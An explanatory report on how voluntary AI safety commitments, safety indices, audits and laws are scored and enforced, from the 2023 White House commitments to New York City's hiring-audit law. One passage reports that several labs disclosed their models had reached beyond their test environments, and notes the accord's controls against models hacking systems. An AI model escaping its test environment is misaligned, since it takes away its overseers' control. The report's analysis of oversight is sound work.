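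Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments. Fifteen of the companies had signed them in 2023 and Apple followed in July 2024. One commitment was to protect unreleased model weights from theft. Scoring a promise like this takes four steps:

1. Split the promise into actions that a company either has or has not taken. For the weights, these were following good cybersecurity practices, running a programme to detect threats from insiders, and limiting access to staff who need it. The eight commitments produced 30 such indicators, all in the commitments' own words.
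2. Search for public evidence. The researchers read blog posts, model cards and company policies, and used an AI search tool to find more. They counted only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports.
3. Assign points. A company got one point if its documents showed that it had taken the action, and otherwise zero. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest with their co-authors.
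4. Invite the company to reply. A reply can correct mistakes and supply evidence that the search missed, and replies raised scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. MIT Technology Review put questions about the White House commitments to the first seven signatories, and six answered.

The researchers disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, largely because the commitments were vague. For example, the companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues decided that, to meet this commitment, a company had to name a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Someone else could reasonably have chosen an easier or harder test.

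### Failure or silence

A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its commitment. The company may have broken the commitment or kept it without telling anyone. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

Suppose ten companies promise to run a programme for detecting insider threats. Six do so, but only three of the six mention it publicly. Scores based on public information would then average 30%, although 60% of the companies kept their promise, and three of the seven zeros would be wrong.

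How strongly a company's silence suggests a broken promise depends on what it promised. A company that promised to publish its safety tests has broken that promise if nobody can find them. Silence is weak evidence that a company failed to protect its model weights, because publishing details of its security could help a thief. But a company can usually confirm that a programme exists without describing how it works. Anthropic was the only one of the 16 companies to do this for its insider risk programme.

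Scores can also be too generous. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them, though only eight made models that produce audio or images. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted those steps.

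### The record on the 2023 White House commitments

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff for evidence. The table shows how much the results differed between actions.

| Promised action | Companies with adequate public evidence (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
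| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Test for all the kinds of risk listed in the commitments | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies scored best on commitments they had other reasons to keep. Describing a model's capabilities helps to sell it, and all 16 companies received the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by a US government institute.

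The weakest area was the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. Only the lower figure fits the other numbers. None of the remaining five companies got more than two of the three points, so the average was at most 10/48, or 21%.

Companies also did badly (34%) on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. Secrecy doesn't explain these zeros well, because a reward attracts reports only if people know about it. They are therefore more likely than the zeros for security to be real failures.

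The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed that September scored 45%. These scores do not show that the commitments changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments. They recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment six months after signing, and that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company kept them.

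### The Seoul safety frameworks

A promise is easier to check if it has a deadline and a public result. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Others joined later, for a total of 20. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework that set out the thresholds at which it would consider risks intolerable and how it would stay below them. It would release details of its thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. If it could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

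At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England, four developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not yet done so by late April 2024.

The record on the Seoul frameworks is mixed. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a framework. They had promised to publish one, so they clearly had not kept that commitment.

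Vague wording in the 12 published frameworks often makes it difficult to predict what a company will decide, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reported this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which assessed the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria for managing risk. The scores were low, which the researchers think may be natural in such a young field.

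A company can also rewrite its framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. If a company promises to stop when its model could help someone build a biological weapon, then adds an exception for when a rival has released a similar model, it can carry on after the rival's release and truthfully say that it is following its framework.

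The companies can defend the change by arguing that a pause by one may achieve little if the others continue, but this was just as true when they made the promise.

### The AI Safety Index

Wang and colleagues scored companies against their own promises, whereas the Index mostly grades them against experts' views of good safety practice. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, produces the Index. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew about. The Institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as zero.

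| Company | Overall grade | Answered the survey | Seoul safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Yes | Published, mostly implemented |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Yes | Published, partly implemented |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Yes | Published, partly implemented |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Yes | Published, mostly implemented |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | Yes | Promised but not published |
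| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | No | Did not sign |
| xAI | F (0.65) | No | Published, partly implemented |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No | Did not sign |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | No | Promised but not published |

Z.ai and Mistral were more than a year late with their frameworks. Anthropic's "implemented" rating warrants some caution because it comes from the company's own answer to the survey.

The companies that answered the survey averaged 1.83, and those that did not averaged 0.58. The companies that did not answer may be less careful, or the experts may have had less evidence in their favour. Not answering can also lower a company's grade directly, because answering the survey is one of the indicators. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. It also cannot verify individual claims, so it has to assume that companies' official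 reports are truthful.

Critics have other objections to the grading. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the Institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risks and that several of the experts share its concerns. Less worried experts might have given higher grades. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, but a company could reject that policy and still keep every promise it has made.

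The experts also chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far they disagreed. This matters when a score is close to a grade boundary. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, missing a C+ by 0.02 points. Even if all seven experts had graded every area, slightly higher grades from about three of them in a single area would have closed that gap.

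Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their models' weights, because the businesses that use such models add their own safety controls. It also argued that outsiders can examine open models independently. This is an advantage, since open weights give anyone white-box access, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. The evidence behind the grades is probably more useful than the grades. The Institute publishes this evidence for each company, so a reader who distrusts the panel can ignore the grades and check, for example, whether a company has published its whistleblowing policy.

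### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a new set of commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (part of SpaceX) and the chip maker NVIDIA. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but not the accord. The signing came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments.

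The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
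2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved in the other layers, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

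The accord does not say what qualifications assessors need, and Desai points out that it also does not specify what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company that gave a team of specialists six months with its models and staff could say it had kept the commitment, but so could one that paid a consultancy to read its policies for a week.

### The deadlines agreed in December

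The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 3 December. The first two columns of the table come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The third lists what outsiders would probably need to see to score each promise.

| Deadline | Commitment | Evidence needed |
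|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size, powers and place in the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and the terms of the contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | The standards |
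| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is following the accord | The date of the meeting and the committee's members |

All of these were still due in early December. The audits themselves have no deadline, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December and wait years for a report without breaking its commitment.

The roadmap is the only item that a company has to publish to keep its promise. For the others, anyone scoring the accord next year will face the same problem as Wang and colleagues, because a company that publishes nothing may still have done what it promised. The promise about the board committee is weaker still, because a company that tries and fails to arrange a meeting has kept it. Each company "will aim to have" its committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*,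 which carries a Reuters report.

The deadlines also come in an awkward order. Companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards in place, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing what it will check. If each company then writes its own standards, the auditor can report only that the company meets those, as with ISO/IEC 42001.

It is also unclear whether existing arrangements count. The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", but the December statement mentions only an auditor. METR staff already work inside Anthropic, though METR has said it did not mean to claim it had audited anything. OpenAI's board already has a Safety and Security Committee. If the companies can meet the deadlines with arrangements like these, scores will again be weak evidence of whether the accord changed their behaviour.

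### The case for the accord and the case against it

Supporters can point out that the accord's first deadlines fall three months after the signing, and Congress rarely passes a law that quickly. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more cautious and called the accord only "a start".

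Voluntary measures are also flexible, as Wang and colleagues explain, because they let companies try different ways of meeting a commitment and focus on something other than avoiding legal liability. This argument is reasonable when applied to outside assessment of AI labs, since nobody yet knows which methods work best and a law passed this year might require every lab to use a poor one.

Voluntary commitments can also prepare the way for law. Stelling and colleagues report that new legislation increasingly includes companies' safety frameworks, which began as voluntary promises, in its reporting requirements. The accord could develop the same way. If the companies share the information, lawmakers could see what the audits cost and what they found.

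Critics reply that companies face no consequences for breaking their commitments. The deadlines carry no penalties (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026), and the accord gives no agency the power to enforce it. At the signing, Trump mentioned a possible ten-person board to police AI safety but named no members (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The task force can ask the companies about their progress, which is more monitoring than Wang and colleagues found for the 2023 commitments, but it cannot fine them under the accord.

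Wang and colleagues add that a public commitment can give the impression of serious action when a company has changed nothing. That risk is greater when people already want something done. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll shortly before the signing, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. If the accord reassures them, it may reduce the pressure for a law.

The missing definition of independence seems the easiest of these faults to fix, since the companies have already agreed to meet and write standards. They could adopt rules on conflicts of interest in January without waiting for Congress. The lack of penalties is harder to make up for. Bad publicity can punish a company that breaks a promise, but only if outsiders find out. The 2023 commitments at least required companies to publish information about their safety tests. Under the accord, the auditors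 report to the board committee, and if the committee doesn't share their reports, the public will learn only that an audit took place.

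## Why companies submit to checks, and what follows when a claim is false

A company may have good reasons to let outsiders check its AI even where no law requires it. Customers can insist on checks. The hospital, for example, could refuse to buy the ranking tool without selection rates for each group, and write into the contract that it can cancel if the figures turn out to be false. Insurers can charge less for a system that has passed tests, which is part of the idea behind AIUC-1. Investors want to avoid companies that are about to lose a large lawsuit, and engineers with several job offers may turn down an employer whose safety claims they don't believe. After an embarrassing failure, a company may also need an outsider to confirm that it has fixed the problem, because people have less reason to trust what the company says.

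The strength of these pressures depends on how much the people applying them demand. If the hospital's purchasing department only wants to see a certificate, the vendor has a reason to look for the cheapest one.

Companies also use voluntary checks to influence the law. The checks may persuade lawmakers that no law is needed, or show them a kind of audit the industry would accept. In September, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release, and that OpenAI backed a bill in Congress that would require outside assessment. A lab that already works with outside evaluators gives up little if the law requires them, and its competitors then have to pay for them too. The bill may still be good, but lawmakers should expect a lab to favour the kind of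 audit it already passes.

### A market in which proof costs 20

A simple model shows when customers alone can get companies to prove their claims. Suppose the quality of ranking tools is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Only the vendor knows its own tool's quality, so buyers pay a price equal to the average quality they expect. A vendor can prove its quality beyond doubt by paying 20 for an audit.

If no vendor did this, buyers would pay 50 for every tool. A vendor with a quality of 90 would do better to buy the audit, because it could then charge 90 and keep 70. The same goes for every vendor above 70. But once all of those have proved their quality, buyers know that a tool without proof is somewhere between 0 and 70, and they pay only 35 for it. The audit is now worth buying for vendors above 55, which pushes the price of an unproven tool down to 27.5, and so on. The process stops at the quality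 t where a vendor does equally well either way:

t − 20 = t/2, so t = 40

The left side is what the vendor keeps if it proves its quality, and the right side is the average quality of the vendors that stay silent.

| Quality | Keeps if it proves its quality | Gets if it stays silent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 | Silence |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | Either |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | Proof |
| 90 | 70 | 20 | Proof |

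Vendors above 40 therefore prove their quality and the rest stay silent. Buyers can infer that a silent vendor is no higher than 40, but they can't tell whether it is at 5 or at 39. The cutoff is twice the cost of the audit (up to a cost of 50), so more vendors would prove their quality if the audit were cheaper, and all but the very worst would if it were free.

The audits also cost the industry an average of 12 per vendor, because 60% of vendors spend 20 each while buyers still pay an average of 50 per tool. If nothing else changed, the audits would only move income from bad vendors to good ones. They are worth having if they help buyers choose or make it profitable for vendors to improve. Suppose a vendor with a quality of 30 could raise it to 60 by spending 15. Without audits, it would be paid 50 either way, so it would have no financial reason to improve. With audits, it would keep 60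 − 20 − 15 = 25 if it improved and 20 if it didn't.

### Lenient audits and harm to people who don't buy

The result holds only if buyers can tell a strict audit from a lenient one. Suppose a lenient auditor charges 5 and will report whatever score the vendor wants, in a document that looks just like a strict auditor's. A vendor whose tool is worth 10 can then buy a report of 90, sell at 90 and keep 85, at least until buyers realise what is happening. Buyers then stop believing any report and go back to paying 50 for everything, so a vendor whose tool is worth 90 gains nothing from a strict audit. If buyers still treat a missing report as a bad sign, every vendor also has to pay 5 for an uninformative report.

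Whether vendors prove their quality also depends on who is harmed when quality is low. The hospital buys the ranking tool, but if the tool is unfair, most of the harm falls on rejected applicants. Suppose that "quality" means fairness to applicants, and that the hospital will pay only a fraction w of its full value. The cutoff equation becomes wt − 20 = wt/2, which gives t = 40/w. If w is 0.5, only vendors above 80 prove their quality. If w is below 0.4, the cutoff is above 100 and no vendor does, even though buyers can recognise a strict audit. In such a market, vendors are more likely to prove a safety claim about a medicines chatbot than a fairness claim about a hiring tool, because a hospital whose patients take dangerous doses is likely to face legal claims from them.

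### Ethics washing

The model allows a more exact definition of ethics washing. A company is ethics washing if it uses a statement or a check to make people think better of its conduct than the facts justify, and could have made the same statement or passed the same check at the same cost even if its conduct had been worse. A vendor at 10 that buys the lenient report of 90 is ethics washing. A vendor at 90 that buys the same report wastes money on worthless evidence, but its claim is true, so it doesn't mislead anyone about the tool.

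The definition leaves out motive because outsiders can rarely establish what a company intended. The hospital can use it to ask what result would have made the vendor fail and how many vendors this auditor has failed. A strict audit with a narrow scope can also be used for ethics washing if the vendor presents it as covering everything. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) mentions two related worries from earlier research, "audit washing" and "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors pick the data or models that give the most flattering figures.

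Defenders of weak early checks reply, plausibly, that these checks build the skills and expectations for stronger ones. If auditors learn on easy cases and the cost of a strict audit falls from 20 to 10, the cutoff in the model drops from 40 to 20. Customers who have seen one audit report may ask better questions about the next. Gerchick and colleagues were able to draw up ten recommendations for future laws because New York's flawed hiring audits were public. But a weak check can also satisfy customers who would otherwise have demanded a better one. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether outsiders can see how weak the check was, which is a good reason to publish the method along with the result.

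### Suing over a safety claim

A voluntary statement can indirectly become legally binding. No general law requires the vendor of the medicines chatbot to say on its website that independent experts have tested the chatbot. But if the vendor tells customers this and it is false, a state can sue under its consumer-protection law, which forbids deceiving people to sell them things.

On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI under laws of this kind, each in its own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and notes that Florida had already sued in June. An Associated Press report published by Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), sets out the main accusations. The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages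 paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, while undermining safety for profit.

The states still have to prove these allegations. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It also says outside experts review its policies and the model's behaviour (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). According to Fortune, all the incidents in the suits may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media has found that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

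The claim about testing will be hard to settle because people can disagree in good faith about how much testing is adequate, just as they can disagree about what "fair" means in "our tool is fair." If OpenAI had promised a particular test on a particular date, the states would only need to find out whether it took place. But if the cases go ahead, the states, unlike a voluntary auditor, can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and OpenAI cannot end the process because it dislikes the questions.

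The threat of a lawsuit can make even an unaudited claim credible if the penalty is large enough. In the model, a vendor at 10 that claims to be at 90, and is believed, gains 80. If the authorities catch one such vendor in ten, the penalty has to exceed 800, eight times the price of the best tool on the market, to make lying unprofitable on average. Companies do sometimes pay large sums. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state over children's safety on its platforms, though a settlement does not establish that a company deceived anyone.

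Deception law gives companies another reason to say little or write vaguely. A law requiring them to publish specific commitments can deal with at least part of that problem.

### California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that ignores its own framework may therefore now be breaking the law as well as a promise. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer complies with its framework, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

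The developer still writes the framework, so it can commit to very little and comply easily. It can also weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore add an exception based on what its competitors do, but it would have to explain the change publicly.

Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the duties in the AI Act apply to them either way. Signing gives them a recognised way to show that they meet those duties, which developers that don't sign have to show by other means. Meta declined to sign when the code came out in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules.

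The two regimes have much in common. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that American and international rules for advanced models repeatedly include safety frameworks, public disclosure of those frameworks and risk assessments. All three depend heavily on what developers write about themselves.

### Audit bills in the United States

Illinois has gone further by requiring yearly independent audits of the safety practices of advanced AI developers (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The requirement is part of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, considers the audit requirement the main difference between the act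 and the California and New York laws.

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced on 23 July. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and sorts these developers by their size over the previous 36 months. The table follows the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors.

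| Developer | Size | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | None, but it must publish a transparency report with each new model |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI | A yearly audit of whether it complies with its own published framework |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on developing AI | The yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed organisation of whether its safeguards are good enough |

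The licensed organisation in the last row would have to judge the company's rules as well as whether the company follows them, unlike an auditor for ISO/IEC 42001. It could see unredacted records at any time, and would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend the model. Most violations would cost up to $1 million a day each, and defying a suspension up to $10 million.

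The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it licenses assessors instead of setting technical standards that would soon be out of date. But safeguards are acceptable under the bill if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether a profitable model's benefits outweigh a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, so an unfair ranking tool would never count.

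The methods for assessing AI systems may not be ready either. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a federal framework that OpenAI had proposed, because its audits and risk evaluations rely on methods "that do not yet exist". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes reliable evaluations as notoriously difficult to construct. Miranda Bogen of the Center told Rubio-Licht that outside assessment also needs measurement standards and a duty to fix what the assessors find, or it could become "a checkbox exercise".

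The bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reports for catastrophic risks from advanced models, and its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. This would clearly appeal to a lab that works nationwide. But if Congress passed the bill and funded it poorly, the country could end up with less oversight than it has now.

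The state laws stand for now. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City has already made audits compulsory for tools much like the one the hospital is considering. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use the tools. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Auditors must report selection-rate ratios, but the law sets no minimum, so it allows a tool with a ratio of 0.6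 as long as the employer publishes the figure.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested how well this worked in the first few months. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked what the students had found and asked employers to correct any errors. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of shop or warehouse staff.

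The 95% of employers with no public audit did not necessarily break the law, because employers have a lot of discretion over whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two hospitals buy the same ranking tool. One gives the tool's score a weight of 51% and a recruiter's opinion 49%, so it needs an audit. The other weights them equally, so it doesn't need one. An outsider cannot tell which hospital is which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit is not evidence of a violation. The employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit it prefers not to publish. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23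 said the law did not apply to them.

New York City's law fixed the measure but let employers decide whether they had to use it. California's SB 53 has the opposite weakness. Computing power and revenue determine which developers it covers, so developers have little room to dispute whether it applies to them, but each writes its own standard.

Suspiciously few of the published ratios, nine out of 386, were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Selective publication could explain the difference, although the study cannot prove it.

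Employers with bad results have a sensible reason to hide them. The fine for not publishing is at most $547,500 a year, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a much larger discrimination case. In the model, the law added this legal risk to the cost of disclosure. If the risk adds 10 to every vendor's cost, the cutoff rises from 40 to 60. The risk is even higher for tools with bad results, so the employers whose audits would be most informative to applicants are the least likely to publish.

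A published audit may not be reliable either. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, so a strict audit and a lenient one can both comply. Gerchick and colleagues analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and showed that missing data could often hide a violation. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men, 45 of 100 women and 20 of 100 applicants who did not state their sex. Without the third group, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. If half of that group were women, but only five of the 20 selected were, the true rates are 33% for women and 43% for men, and the ratio is 0.77.

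The law relies on job applicants, who are not buyers, to protect themselves by reading the audit and perhaps applying elsewhere. In the first study, students who failed to find an audit report clicked through an average of 19 pages before their time ran out. None of the reports explained enough to help an applicant decide. Someone who needs a job may also apply regardless of what the report contains.

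In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The responsible city agency had found one problem when it looked at 32 companies' audits, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. In addition, 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

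All 32 companies were on researchers' lists of employers that had published audits. So even the Comptroller's count of 17 covers only employers that had at least tried to comply, and leaves out the much larger number that published nothing.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints and closer checks of published audits. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of the main findings matches DLA Piper's.

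The agency has since become more active. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, a larger budget and staff, and a new division for research and data analysis. It advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. More inspectors could catch employers that publish defective audits or wrongly claim to be exempt, but they could not act against the hospital that gives the tool's score and the recruiter's opinion equal weight, because it is obeying the law.
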